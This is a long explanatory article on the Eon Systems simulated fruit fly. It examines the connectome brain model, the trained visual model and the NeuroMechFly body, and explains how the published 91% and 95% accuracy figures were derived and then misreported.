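*Behavioral Modulation by Spontaneous Activity of Dopamine Neurons* (Ichinose, Tanimoto and Yamagata, 2017) reviews evidence that many of the fly's dopamine neurons fire without any stimulus, that this firing reflects the fly's internal state, and that altering it genetically changes behaviour. Kakaria and de Bivort's compass model, from which Shiu's team took several of their values, did include background input, at an average of five spikes a second. Researchers have since begun to add resting activity to whole-brain models. One example is BrainTrace, a training method cited in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026). BrainTrace's developers applied it to a spiking model of the resting activity of different brain regions.

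Finally, the model has no learning, hunger or neuromodulation, so apart from random variation it responds to the thousandth taste of sugar just as it did to the first. About 7% of neurons probably release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, which in a living fly can change how other cells respond for some time. In the model, these neurons act like any other excitatory neuron, and their effect on a target fades within milliseconds. Eon Systems says its simulation also largely lacks the effects of arousal, mating, egg-laying and recent experience, all of which alter a real fly's responses. Some of these gaps can be filled by hand. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* adds odour learning to the same equations, using components that come from neither the wiring map nor Shiu's model.

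### The trained model of the visual system

The second brain model in Eon's fly covers only vision and works quite differently from the first. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which simulates 64 cell types in the pathways that detect motion. The virtual body's developers had already built it into the body, and Eon passes its activity on to the matching neurons in Shiu's model.

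Its wiring comes from two earlier, partial maps of the optic lobe, not from the FlyWire fly. Lappalainen's team combined the maps, worked out the typical connections around one point in the visual field, and repeated that pattern across a hexagonal grid of 721 columns, arranged much like the facets of the eye. The resulting model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The flickering dots in Eon's video therefore show an idealised visual system rather than any one fly's.

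The neurons in this model have voltages that vary smoothly instead of spiking, and each neuron affects the ones it connects to only when its voltage is above a certain level. The wiring map determines which neurons connect and through how many synapses, while data on transmitters and receptors determine whether each connection excites or inhibits. The 734 remaining unknowns are the time constant and resting voltage of each cell type and the strength per synapse for each pairing of cell types.

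To find these numbers, the team trained the network to detect motion. They showed it video clips, and a second, small network used its activity to estimate the direction and speed of motion in each part of the image. The second network received the activity from only one instant, so it could not compare successive frames, and the simulated visual system had to work out the motion. The team used gradient descent, the standard method for training artificial neural networks, to adjust the 734 numbers and improve the estimates. The training used no recordings from living flies.

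The researchers trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies of real neurons. Together, these versions correctly predicted whether cells respond more to light or to dark for all 32 cell types whose preference was already known. They also predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion, as biologists had already found in living flies.

Training was essential for part of this. When the team kept the wiring but gave the neurons random properties, the network still predicted well which cells prefer light and which prefer dark, but poorly predicted their sensitivity to the direction of motion. Andregg took Eon's fly as a sign of how much information the wiring alone holds. For motion vision, at least, the wiring holds only part of the information needed to predict how cells respond.

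Even wiring and training together did not always determine how a cell behaves. One type of T4 cell responds to upward motion in real flies. In some of the 50 trained versions it did the same, in others it preferred downward motion, and in a third group it had no preference. The versions with the correct preference had the lowest average error on the task, but only by a small margin (5.297, against 5.316 for those that preferred downward motion).

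Shiu's model isn't trained, and it has only one adjustable number, though it has nearly ten times as many connections as Lappalainen's network. Its successes are therefore easier to credit to the wiring, and Shiu's team could simulate the whole brain without first deciding what task each part performs. But one of Lappalainen's experiments suggests where this approach will fail. The team retrained their network with one set of properties shared by all the excitatory cell types, another by all the inhibitory types, and a third by the few mixed types. Its predictions became about as poor as those of the network with random properties. Shiu's neurons are even more uniform, since they differ only in their wiring and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. That may do little harm in the feeding circuit, where the main question is which neurons become active. But a T4 cell detects motion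 because some of its inputs arrive later than others, and a model in which every neuron responds at the same speed will probably reproduce that badly.

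## Laboratory tests of the brain model, and where the 91% and 95% come from

Before Eon gave the brain model a virtual body, Shiu's team had tested it against living flies. The model predicts, for example, that a fly will stick out its proboscis when a certain type of neuron fires. Researchers can use genetic tools to switch that type on or off in a living fly and test the prediction. Shiu's team compared 164 such predictions with laboratory results. These comparisons are the best evidence that the model captures something about how a fly's brain works. They are also the most likely source of the accuracy figures in Eon's announcements. Eon's chief executive and several journalists have applied those figures to things the tests did not measure.

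Most of the experiments used optogenetics, a technique for controlling neurons with light. Researchers breed flies in which one type of neuron makes a light-sensitive channel. With one kind of channel, red light makes the neurons fire, and with another, green light silences them. The team fixed each fly to a glass slide with nail polish, shone a laser on it and watched its proboscis. To find out whether a neuron responds to a taste, they used calcium imaging. The neuron makes a protein that glows more brightly when the cell is active, and a microscope records the glow.

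### From sugar to the proboscis

The team first stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the model's brain, at rates from 10 to 200 spikes a second. Of the 127,400 neurons in the model, only 45 fired at the lowest rate and 455 at the highest. Several of the 16 motor neurons that control the proboscis fired, including MN9 and MN11, which earlier researchers had seen respond to sugar in living flies. The MN9 on the opposite side of the brain fired more than the one on the same side. This fits the behaviour of real flies, which curve the proboscis towards the food when they taste it on one side.

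The team ran two more sets of simulations to identify the neurons that matter for feeding. In the first, they activated each of the 200 most active neurons alone and called it sufficient for feeding if MN9 fired. In the second, they stimulated the sugar neurons while silencing the 200 one at a time. They called a neuron necessary if silencing it cut MN9's firing by at least 20% at any of eight stimulation rates. The model predicted that 47 neurons were sufficient and that 14 of those were also necessary. Silencing a single neuron generally had the largest effect when the sugar signal was weak, probably because a strong signal can reach MN9 by other routes.

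Shiu and some of the same colleagues had already found ten types of neuron in living flies that respond to sugar and make the proboscis extend. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, and eight made MN9 fire. Five of the ten are necessary for a living fly to extend its proboscis to sugar. Silencing three of those five in the model reduced MN9's firing enough to meet the 20% cut-off. Silencing a fourth also reduced it, but by less than 20%.

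Ten out of ten is a good result when fewer than 0.4% of the model's neurons respond to even the strongest sugar signal. But the team knew about these cell types before building the model, and set its one adjustable number, the weight per synapse, so that sugar would drive MN9. The comparison therefore shows that the model can reproduce a known circuit, which is easier than predicting an unknown one.

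The team also tested whether any network with the same mix of strong and weak connections would behave this way. They randomly shuffled the connection weights and stimulated the sugar neurons 100 times a second. MN9 fired in every simulation with the original weights but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled weights, probably because shuffling breaks up the chains of strong connections between the sugar neurons and MN9. Most connections in the map are very weak, so a signal sent through a random selection of them will usually die out.

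This control shows that a brain-sized network does not make MN9 fire by default. The comparison is less even than the 100 to 1 result makes it look, because the team chose the weight per synapse so that the true wiring would succeed at this stimulation rate, and they describe no such tuning for the shuffled networks. Shuffling also destroys every regularity in the brain at once, so the result cannot show how accurate the wiring has to be, or whether a much rougher map with the right types of cell in the right order would have worked as well.

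### Bitter, salty and watery tastes

Bitter tastes stop a fly from feeding, and stimulating the model's bitter-sensing neurons likewise suppressed MN9. In the model, this suppression happens at the neurons just before the motor neurons, which matches earlier calcium imaging. Sugar and bitter activated almost entirely separate sets of neurons, with only two responding to both.

The team then tested a group of taste neurons whose effect on the proboscis nobody had described. These neurons carry a receptor called Ir94e and respond to low concentrations of salt and the presentation of male genitals, among other things. In the model, they suppressed MN9. One might have expected them to encourage feeding, because earlier work had suggested that they help attract flies to low salt.

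To test this, the team activated the Ir94e neurons in living flies while offering a weak sugar solution, and fewer flies extended the proboscis. When the solution was 20 times as strong, activating the bitter neurons still stopped the flies from responding, but activating the Ir94e neurons did not. The model had predicted this difference as well. Each comparison used about 30 flies, which is enough to show an effect of this size.

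The Ir94e result is the most persuasive in the paper, because the model's prediction contradicted what researchers had thought and the flies then behaved as predicted. Like the bitter result, though, it depends on the assumption that glutamate always inhibits, and it disappears from the model when that assumption is removed.

The model predicted that the pathway for water overlaps heavily with the one for sugar. The team adjusted each taste input until MN9 fired at 40 spikes a second. At that level, sugar activated 377 neurons and water 391, with 250 in common. Calcium imaging confirmed that two neuron types in the predicted water pathway, Fudog and Zorro, respond to water.

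The team next silenced 11 types of neuron in thirsty flies and offered them water. The model had predicted that silencing six of these types would make the flies less likely to extend the proboscis, and this happened for five of the six. It had predicted no such effect for the other five types, and four had none. The model was therefore right about nine of the 11 types. The sample is small, but the test is fair because silencing reduced proboscis extension for six types and not for the other five, so making the same prediction every time would have been right for six types at most.

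The model also predicted that sugar and water signals reinforce each other. Until then, researchers had linked only the water-sensing neurons to drinking. When the team silenced the sugar-sensing neurons, fewer flies extended the proboscis to plain water. Silencing the water-sensing neurons also made flies consume less of a weak sugar solution, but those neurons respond to weak sugar solutions anyway, so this result does not show that the two pathways reinforce each other.

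### Antennal grooming

The team also tested a circuit they had not tuned the model to. When something touches or vibrates a fly's antennae, sensory neurons there activate two types of neuron in the brain, aBN1 and aBN2. These activate two descending neurons, aDN1 and aDN2, which make the fly start grooming. Some members of the team had worked out this circuit in living flies years earlier.

Shiu's team stimulated 147 of the sensory neurons in the model, and all four types responded. They then took the 300 most active neurons and looked for any that could make aDN1 fire. Apart from aDN1 itself, they found only aBN1, aDN2 and two others with a very weak effect. They also silenced the 300 one at a time, which reduced aDN1's firing by more than 20% only for aBN1, aDN2 and one neuron of the aBN2 class. By specifying only the inputs and outputs, the team identified members of every known stage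 of the circuit and almost no other neurons.

The model also made a prediction that would have been hard to get by looking at the wiring map. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antennae connect directly to aBN1. JO-CE makes 103 synapses onto it, and JO-F makes 78. Activating either group in a living fly triggers grooming, but in the model JO-CE activated aBN1 strongly and JO-F barely did. The team found the same difference when they activated each group with light while imaging aBN1 in at least five flies.

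In the model, JO-F also activates three neurons, probably inhibitory, that connect to aBN1 and cancel out JO-F's direct input, which may explain why the two groups differ. When the team silenced these three neurons in the simulation, JO-F could activate aBN1. The difference between the groups is an experimental result, but the explanation is still a hypothesis because nobody had tried silencing the neurons in a living fly when the paper appeared.

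The paper reports one use of the model outside feeding and grooming, by another team. Sapkal and colleagues stimulated the model's walking neurons and sugar neurons together, and correctly identified neurons that regulate walking. This is some evidence that the model is useful for behaviours its makers did not choose.

### The screen of 106 cell types

The largest test, which probably produced the 95%, screened neurons in the subesophageal zone, the brain's main feeding region. Researchers had bred flies that let them control 138 types of neuron there, one type at a time. Two groups working separately matched these types to neurons in the FlyWire map, and the team kept the 106 types on which the groups clearly agreed.

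For each type, the team asked whether activating it would make the fly lift the rostrum, the part of the proboscis that MN9 controls. In the model, they made the neurons fire 50 times a second and counted any MN9 firing as a "yes". In the laboratory, they activated the same type with red light in ten flies and watched for five seconds, without knowing which type they were testing. If any fly moved its proboscis, they bred a second batch and checked specifically for movement of the rostrum.

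| | Rostrum extended in living flies | Rostrum did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95.3%. But most neurons in the region do not cause extension, so predicting "no" for every type would have been correct for 92 types, or 86.8%. The model made 5 errors, compared with the 14 that always predicting "no" would have produced.

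The model's skill is easier to see in the 14 neuron types that do cause extension. It predicted that 11 types would cause extension, and 10 of them did. Eleven types chosen at random would have included one or two of the 14 on average. So the model is much better than chance at finding neurons that trigger feeding, but it misses more than a quarter of these types, which the 95% figure doesn't show.

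Shiu and colleagues trace failures in the screen to particular neurons. Some, such as Phantom and Tentacular, inhibit other neurons, but the model has no resting activity for them to suppress. Another, Usnea, probably acts through a neuropeptide.

The model was also wrong about Usnea in other experiments. It predicted that Usnea responds to both sugar and water, but in living flies it responds only to water. Usnea was also the only type in the water test that proved necessary when the model had predicted no effect. It connects back to the sugar- and water-sensing neurons, and the team suspects that it adjusts how strongly they respond.

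The score also depends on how strongly the team stimulated the simulated neurons, and the 95.3% comes from the most favourable of the three rates. At 200 spikes a second, the model wrongly predicted extension for five more neuron types. At 10 spikes a second, it predicted extension for only six types, apparently five of them correctly (the published sentence reverses the two numbers). Accuracy was therefore about 91% at 10 spikes a second, and about the same at 200 if the stronger stimulation corrected none of the original four misses. This is presumably why Shiu and colleagues claim only "greater than 90% accuracy" for the screen.

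A yes-or-no score also hides differences in degree. A neuron type that made one fly in ten lift its rostrum counts the same as one that worked in all ten, and a single spike from MN9 counts the same as vigorous firing. The team scored it this way because they do not trust the model's absolute firing rates and nobody knows exactly how MN9's firing rate relates to movement. But a high score does not mean that the model can predict how strongly or how often a fly will respond.

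### One figure for 164 predictions

Overall, 91% of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check were consistent with experiment. They also report a figure of 84% that excludes the screen, because most of the cell types in it had no effect on MN9.

Of the 164 predictions, 106 were for cell types in the screen, and 101 of those were correct. At 84% accuracy, about 49 of the other 58 were also correct. That makes 150 correct predictions out of 164, or 91.5%, which agrees with the published figure. About two-thirds of all the predictions came from the screen, and 91 of the 150 correct ones were that nothing would happen.

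The 84% figure is the better guide to how far to trust the model about a feeding or grooming neuron, though it has problems of its own. The 58 predictions include different kinds of test, such as whether a neuron responds to a taste and whether silencing it changes behaviour. Some concern cell types the team already knew to be important, and all concern circuits the team chose because biologists understood them well. The figure is a poor guide to how the model would do on courtship, navigation or sleep.

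Overall accuracy was fairly stable when the team varied the model's settings, although its chosen settings did best. Accuracy fell to 88% with synapses 30% stronger and to 85% with synapses 30% weaker. It fell to 89% with inhibition 50% stronger relative to excitation, and to 88% with inhibition 50% weaker.

### How the figures changed meaning

In the passage of his announcement that Human Progress reprinted, Wissner-Gross correctly attributed the 95% to the 2024 model. He wrote that it "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy" and added that it had no body, but he did not say which test he meant. The main text of the 2024 paper never gives 95% as an accuracy, and uses the number only for confidence intervals and for how often the model's predictions stayed the same when the team altered the strength of its synapses.

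The screen is the most plausible source of the 95% figure, because 101 out of 106 is 95.3% and lifting the rostrum is a motor behaviour. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Wissner-Gross may have misread one of the other figures. If he did mean the screen, "motor behavior" is a very broad name for one movement of the mouthparts, and he left out the lower figure the paper gives for all its tests combined.

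Andregg made a larger change the next day, when he wrote that "the uploaded fly has 91% behavior accuracy". The number matches the paper's overall result, and the four ingredients he credited for it all belong to the brain model, not the virtual body. The 91% could also come from the screen, where 10 of the 11 types that the model predicted would cause extension did so, but Shiu and colleagues state the figure outright only for the overall result.

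Either way, the figure refers to predictions that Shiu's team made about living flies using a brain model with no body. The 2024 tests did not score the walking, steering or self-cleaning that the uploaded fly in Andregg's sentence does in its arena. Even "behavior" is only partly right, because some of the 164 predictions were about whether a neuron becomes active, not what the fly does. No published measurement supports the natural reading of the sentence, which is that the fly in the video behaves like a real one 91% of the time.

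Eon Systems gave no accuracy figure in its technical post two days later. Alexander Bates, a Harvard neurobiologist who co-wrote the 2024 paper, told The Verge, in the article that TechYes copied, that Eon still had not explained the 91% in that post. He also said that someone should evaluate the virtual fly against real data with "clearly defined metrics".

Journalists' accounts of the 95% figure departed further from the original research. Tangermann wrote that the 2024 model had predicted the motor behaviour "of the simulated fly", but that research had no simulated fly, and the model's predictions were about real ones. In April 2026, Wright reported in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* that an AI algorithm could match the firing of the virtual neurons to that of neurons in a real fly brain with 95% accuracy, and attributed this to Eon.

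Wright's version is the most misleading, because it implies that someone recorded a fly's neurons and found that the simulation reproduced their activity almost exactly. The screen compared whether MN9 fired in the model with whether a fly's rostrum moved, and it recorded no neurons. Shiu and colleagues themselves distrust the model's firing rates, which is close to the opposite of what Wright reported. An AI algorithm didn't do any matching either, since the brain model is a fixed set of equations that nobody trained.

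The 91% figure was also still in circulation in December 2026, when Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) described 139,255 neurons driving a simulated body "to walk and groom at 91% behavior accuracy". The accuracy figure comes from an earlier version of the map than the neuron count does, and walking was not among the behaviours that Shiu's team used to test the model.

### What it would take to score the simulated fly

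To give the embodied fly an accuracy figure, Eon would have to specify which behaviours it was measuring and film living flies doing them. Researchers could put hungry flies in an arena with patches of sugar, dust their antennae, and record how long each fly takes to start grooming, how long it grooms, how often it stops at food and which way it turns when it leaves. They could then put the simulated fly in a copy of the arena and compare the measurements. The living flies would all need to be in a similar state, because the model has no hunger or thirst to adjust.

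The walking gait should count for little in the score, since the motor controllers would make it look much the same whatever the brain model did. At most, the brain model determines which actions the fly takes and when. Even there, Eon's team set by hand how strongly a sensory event activates the model's neurons and how much a descending neuron's activity changes the fly's turning speed. If they adjusted these settings until the fly looked right, they would need to test the fly in situations they had not used for the adjustment.

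Any score would also need something to compare it with, as the 95% from the screen did. A natural choice is the three-line program that Preserving Hope offers as a substitute for the brain model. The program grooms if there is dust, feeds if there is sugar, and otherwise walks forward. If it scored 90% on some measure of behaviour, a brain model that scored 91% would have added almost nothing. Living flies also differ from one another, so we shouldn't expect a simulation to match one group of flies better than a second group of flies does.

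A stronger test would interfere with particular neurons, as Shiu's team did successfully. In living flies, aBN1 is at least partly necessary for antennal grooming. Researchers could silence it in the simulated fly and in real ones, dust both, and see whether grooming falls by a similar amount. They could do the same with dozens of other neurons, including many that nobody has studied. The three-line program has no aBN1, so it could not make these predictions, and matching results would be evidence for the wiring itself.

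None of this would show that the activity inside the simulation resembles the activity inside a fly. The Carboncopies Foundation argues that an emulation should be judged by this resemblance rather than by success at a task, and that the model's neurons should fire in the same patterns, sequences and rhythms as a living fly's. To check that, researchers would need to record many neurons in real flies as they walk, groom and feed, then compare the recordings with the simulation cell by cell. The current model has no resting activity, so it would be a poor match even for a fly that was standing still.

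## The demonstration: how the brain model and the virtual body are connected

To let the brain model sense and move in an arena, Eon connected it to NeuroMechFly v2, a simulated fly body from Pavan Ramdya's laboratory at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. Ramdya's team had already made this body walk, turn and find the source of a smell without a connectome. How much the video shows about the brain model therefore depends on which tasks Eon gave to the model and which it left to the body's software.

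### A body that could already walk

The body's shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly, and it has 87 joints that can move independently. MuJoCo, a physics engine, simulates the body by calculating how gravity, friction, collisions and the forces at the joints move it from one instant to the next. A motor controller sets a target angle for each joint, and MuJoCo calculates the resulting movement, so a leg that runs into an obstacle stops short of its target.

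*NeuroMechFly v2* (Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues, 2024) gave the body eyes and a sense of smell. Each eye is a camera whose picture the program reduces to 721 points, one for each column of the visual model. Sensors on the antennae and near the mouth detect odours. Each foot sticks to the surface while its leg is standing and lets go when the leg swings, so the fly can walk up a vertical wall. The paper did not add taste, so Eon presumably added it by checking what the legs and proboscis were touching.

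The body's 87 joints reflect its anatomical detail, but the walking software controls fewer than half of them. FlyGym, the software package that contains the body, has seven powered movements per leg, or 42 in total. The outer segments of the feet bend passively when pushed.

The leg movements come from a film of one fly. Wang-Chen and colleagues recorded a female walking straight along a small chamber with prisms for walls, which gave them three views of her at once. They marked the leg joints by hand in 0.3 seconds of film and cut out 16 steps. They discarded seven because the leg's position at the end of the step was too far from its starting position for the step to repeat smoothly. They then tried 30 combinations of the other nine and kept the one that carried the simulated fly furthest forward with the least sideways drift.

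To combine these steps into a gait, the software runs six oscillators, one for each leg. Each repeats its cycle 12 times a second by default. An oscillator's position in its cycle determines which point of the recorded step the leg should be at, according to FlyGym's *Controlling locomotion with CPGs*. The oscillators keep one another in a tripod pattern, in which three legs stand while the other three swing. Two further rules lift a leg that has slipped into a gap or bumped into something.

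This controller needs only two numbers as input, one for each side of the body. Stimpfling and Wang-Chen, in *Encapsulating custom code into Gym environments*, a tutorial for users of the software, call them *δ*<sub>L</sub> and *δ*<sub>R</sub>. On each side:

stride length = |*δ*| × recorded stride length

stepping direction = forward if *δ* > 0, otherwise backward

With values of 1.2 on the left and 0.2 on the right, the left legs take steps 20% longer than the recorded ones and the right legs take steps a fifth of the recorded length, so the fly curves to the right. The tutorial calls this a very simplified model of turning.

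Very simple programs can set the two numbers well enough to find food. In one of Wang-Chen and colleagues' demonstrations, the program compared smells on the left and right of the head, multiplied the differences by fixed weights and used the result to steer. The fly reached an attractive odour while avoiding two unpleasant ones. In another, a small network trained by reinforcement learning steered the fly around an obstacle to an odour source, and succeeded in eight of the nine runs the team illustrated. Neither demonstration used a connectome, so Eon's fly walking to its food is weak evidence about the brain model.

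### One 15-millisecond cycle

In Eon's fly, the brain model selects the commands. The brain and the body take turns running, each for 15 milliseconds of simulated time. Suppose the fly has just put a foreleg on a patch of sugar.

The program registers the contact and activates sugar-sensing neurons in the brain model. Eon's team had to decide which neurons a given contact should activate and how fast they should fire. At 100 spikes a second, one of the rates Shiu's team used, each neuron would fire once or twice in the 15 ms.

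The brain model then runs for 15 ms. A spike takes 1.8 ms to affect the next neuron, so a signal could cross up to eight synapses in one cycle, but it will usually cross fewer because each neuron also needs time to reach its threshold. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) applied the same neuron equations to the map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord and connected the resulting model to a virtual body. Sugar on the proboscis made it extend after 54 to 81 ms, which would be about four to six of Eon's cycles.

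The program then reads the activity of a few output neurons and translates it into a command. Fifteen milliseconds is a very short time to measure a firing rate. For example, when sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second in the brain model, MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, fires about 67 times a second. That averages about one spike per cycle, so one cycle is not enough to distinguish a moderate response from a strong one. Eon may average over several cycles, but it has not published the formula.

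The controllers then move the body for 15 ms, and MuJoCo calculates where everything ends up. If the leg has left the sugar, the program stops activating the sugar-sensing neurons, and the next cycle starts with different input.

Eon Systems acknowledges that a 15 ms time step may be too slow for some behaviours. It probably does little harm to walking, because each walking step lasts about 83 ms at the controller's default speed, which lets the brain model change its commands five or six times. Escape would be harder to reproduce. According to Muñoz Arias, a living fly's jump motor neuron fires only about 0.3 ms after a spike in the giant fibre, the descending neuron that triggers take-off.

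### The neurons that Eon reads

Eon uses two types of descending neuron, DNa01 and DNa02, for steering, and there is good evidence for this choice. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* reports that, in recordings from walking flies, DNa02 activity predicted large, fast turns and DNa01 activity predicted smaller, slower ones. The two types have largely separate inputs in the brain and targets in the nerve cord.

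Flies steer by changing the length of their strides. Yang, Brezovec and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained descending control of steering in walking Drosophila*, found that one type of descending neuron lengthens strides on the outside of a turn while another weakens those on the inside. DNa02 shortens the strides on its own side. The two-number controller can imitate this easily. If the forward command set both numbers to 1 and activity in the left DNa02 subtracted 0.8 from the left one, the left legs would take short steps and the fly would turn left. (These numbers are only an illustration, as Eon has not released its own.)

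Forward speed depends on a descending neuron called oDN1, and grooming depends on the antennal descending neurons, including aDN1. Eon reads feeding from MN9, a motor neuron rather than a descending neuron.

Researchers have not yet measured how the firing rates of most descending neurons relate to movement in living flies, and Eon's team chose these relationships themselves. They also chose how fast the sensory neurons fire in response to each stimulus. Eon Systems describes such mappings as "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand" and suggests that more recordings from living flies could replace the guesses.

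Two later simulations show how much these choices can matter. Muñoz Arias let the position sensors in the virtual legs fire up to 200 times a second, a rate he calls a guess. At that rate the legs resisted being pushed, as a real fly's do, but at 100 the reflex disappeared. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, activating DNa02 raised the activity of the leg motor neurons on the same side, as the researchers had expected. But their rule for converting that activity into steps made the simulated fly turn away from the active side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. Eon could ensure that its fly turned the right way by connecting DNa02 directly to a steering command, but then Eon, not the simulation, determines the direction of the turn.

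### From dust to grooming and from sugar to feeding

The table follows the two main behaviours in the video from the event that starts them to the movement.

| Stage | Grooming | Feeding | What determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Virtual dust builds up | A leg or the proboscis touches sugar | Eon's program |
| Sensory neurons | Touch-sensitive neurons of the antennae | Sugar-sensing neurons | Eon's choice, guided by laboratory studies |
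| Route through the brain | Relay neurons to aDN1 | Relay neurons to MN9 | The wiring map and Shiu's neuron model |
| Command | Activity in aDN1 means "groom" | Activity in MN9 means "feed" | Eon's choice, guided by laboratory studies |
| Movement | Forelegs brush the antennae | Proboscis extends | Motor controllers; Eon has not described the one for feeding |

Real dust has to bend or shake an antenna before the neurons there respond. NeuroMechFly v2 has jointed antennae whose movements a program can measure, but Eon's team skipped this step and let the virtual dust activate the neurons directly. The model's wiring then has to carry the activity through the right relay neurons to aDN1. This could have failed, but Shiu's team had already shown in 2024 that it works, so this part of the video repeats an earlier result with a body attached.

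Once grooming starts, the controller determines how the forelegs move, rather than the brain model. The original NeuroMechFly could already replay the recorded leg movements of grooming flies. In the passage reprinted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, Wissner-Gross also credits research by Özdil and colleagues on how flies coordinate their body parts while grooming.

Eon's program also determines much of the timing. How soon the fly stops to groom depends on how fast the imaginary dust builds up and how much activity in aDN1 counts as a command. How soon it starts walking again depends on how fast the dust clears.

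Eon has not explained what stops the walking when grooming begins. *Descending neuron population dynamics during odor-evoked and spontaneous limb-dependent behaviors* describes how groups of neurons in a living brain may compete until one wins and its action goes ahead. In Eon's demonstration, either the brain model's wiring or the program could select the behaviour, and the video would look the same. The wiring selects it if activity from the antennae silences oDN1. If the program instead gives grooming priority whenever aDN1 is active, the wiring only signals that there is dust.

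It is also unclear what makes the fly walk. The brain model has no resting activity, so oDN1 stays silent unless a stimulus reaches it. The taste cues may do this, or Eon may be activating oDN1 all the time and letting other signals interrupt. In the second case, the fly's wandering would come from a setting in the program.

Eon's fly tastes with its legs as well as its proboscis, but the wiring may not be able to start feeding when the legs touch sugar. Real flies extend the proboscis when their feet touch sugar. But when Muñoz Arias ran the two maps that include the nerve cord, sugar under the feet never made MN9 fire in either. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* reports the same failure in the female map, where the sugar-sensing neurons of the legs provide 0.02% of MN9's input and those of the proboscis provide 7.6%.

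Eon's brain model uses a different map, so it might do better. Eon says only that taste inputs on the legs activate taste inputs in the brain. If the program treats sugar on the foot as though it were on the proboscis, the fly starts eating because of a connection that Eon added.

The rest of the route to MN9 is the best-tested part of the system, although Shiu's team tuned the model to it. Taste also makes Eon's fly turn and slow down near food. The slowing could well come from the wiring, since Sapkal and colleagues had already used the brain model to find neurons that regulate walking in response to sugar.

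The last step, the movement of the proboscis, did not come with the body. Wang-Chen and colleagues listed feeding among the behaviours "not yet implemented" in NeuroMechFly v2. Eon must therefore have added some way to extend the proboscis when MN9 becomes active. This could be as simple as an animation that starts when MN9's firing rate reaches a threshold, or the movement could follow the firing rate closely.

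### Vision and escape

The visual model barely affects what Eon's fly does, but in an earlier demonstration, Wang-Chen and colleagues used it to make one simulated fly follow another. A program picked out the leading fly from the activity of 34 types of visual neuron and steered the follower towards it. On flat ground with the head held steady, the follower kept up in all 11 trials. In EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate* (2024), Wang-Chen said that combining the visual model with the simulated fly lets researchers see how real neurons might respond to what the virtual fly sees.

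Eon connected the visual model to the brain model rather than to a steering program, which is closer to how a fly works but harder to get right. Muñoz Arias later made a similar connection with the two newer maps. With the male map, a pattern rotating around the fly made it turn in the same direction, at about 4 degrees per second. With the female map, it turned only to the right, which he attributes to missing data on the left eye. The effect is small, but it suggests that vision could eventually steer a fly like Eon's.

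Eon has not yet given the body an escape behaviour, and NeuroMechFly v2 came without control of the wings. In Muñoz Arias's simulation with the male map, a dark disc expanding on one side of the fly drove the giant fibre above 100 spikes a second, and a separate program monitoring the giant fibre then signalled a take-off. The fly did not take off, because his walking and flight simulations use different bodies.

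### The steering wheel and the nerve cord

Eon Systems compares its handful of output neurons to the controls of a car. Someone who knows the steering and pedal positions can predict the car's path fairly well without modelling the engine. Eon argues that one can likewise read a few descending neurons and leave the details of leg movement to a controller.

Experiments on headless flies partly support this. *Descending control of motor sequences in Drosophila* (Simpson, 2024) reports that a headless fly can get back on its feet after being knocked over and can take a few steps if prodded, but it does not walk. So the nerve cord contains machinery for moving the legs, but it needs signals from the brain to use it properly.

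A headless fly will still groom when dust lands on it, so the nerve cord can start a behaviour without the brain. In Eon's design, the simulated fly can groom only when the brain model sends a command.

Some descending neurons work by activating others, whereas a car's steering wheel works whatever the brake is doing. In *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control*, Braun, Hurtak and colleagues (2024) found that some descending neurons that seemed to command a behaviour alone activate many others. When the researchers removed this wider network, neurons that normally recruit many others produced only simple, stereotyped movements. The links between descending neurons are in the brain, so the brain model contains them, and activity in one descending neuron may well spread to others in the simulation. However, Eon's interface reads only a few descending neurons.

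Hsu and Bhandawat (2016), in *Organization of descending neurons in Drosophila melanogaster*, applied dye to the neck and estimated that a fly has about 1,100 descending neurons, somewhat fewer than the FlyWire map contains. Eon Systems names only four types for the behaviours in its video. It acknowledges that this interface is much simpler than a real fly's, and suggests using the virtual fly to predict what the other descending neurons do by noting when each becomes active.

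A fly's walking speed depends on its body as well as its brain's commands, just as a car's speed depends on its engine as well as the position of the accelerator. Muñoz Arias tested something very similar by keeping the wiring the same while changing the simulated motors and muscles in the legs. The fly's walking speed varied from about 5 to 14 millimetres a second, but how far it turned in response to a moving pattern hardly changed. The brain can therefore determine a fly's direction without determining its speed.

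Simulating the nerve cord is the obvious way to do better, but it has not yet produced a walking fly. With both of the newer maps, Muñoz Arias found that the virtual legs resisted a push, as real ones do, but the wiring could not hold the body up, and the fly tipped over when all six legs were on the ground. In a different neuron model, which uses smoothly varying firing rates instead of spikes, the circuits for individual legs did produce a rhythm, at 11 to 14 cycles a second, but the six legs never coordinated.

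To make his fly walk, he used NeuroMechFly's walking controller, which Eon had also modified, and gave it commands from three types of descending neuron. He labels the controller a "stand-in". He also keeps a numbered list of about 150 assumptions in the whole simulation so that others can see which parts he supplied. He thinks the coordination may be missing because synapse strengths are unknown, because the model lacks neuromodulators and most electrical synapses, or because the virtual body moves differently from a real one.

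Eon's shortcut was reasonable, because nobody has yet produced coordinated walking from the nerve cord's wiring with this kind of neuron model. The car analogy justifies using the shortcut to study how a brain chooses between actions, but it is a poor defence of calling the result an uploaded animal, because a fly's nerve cord is part of the animal and has its own reflexes and rhythms.

### Imitation, reinforcement or hand-coding

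Accounts differ on how the controllers learned to move the body. Eon Systems describes them as slightly modified NeuroMechFly controllers, trained by imitation learning to reproduce fly behaviour. The Transmitter reported that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to "stitch the pieces together" and train the networks to walk like a fly.

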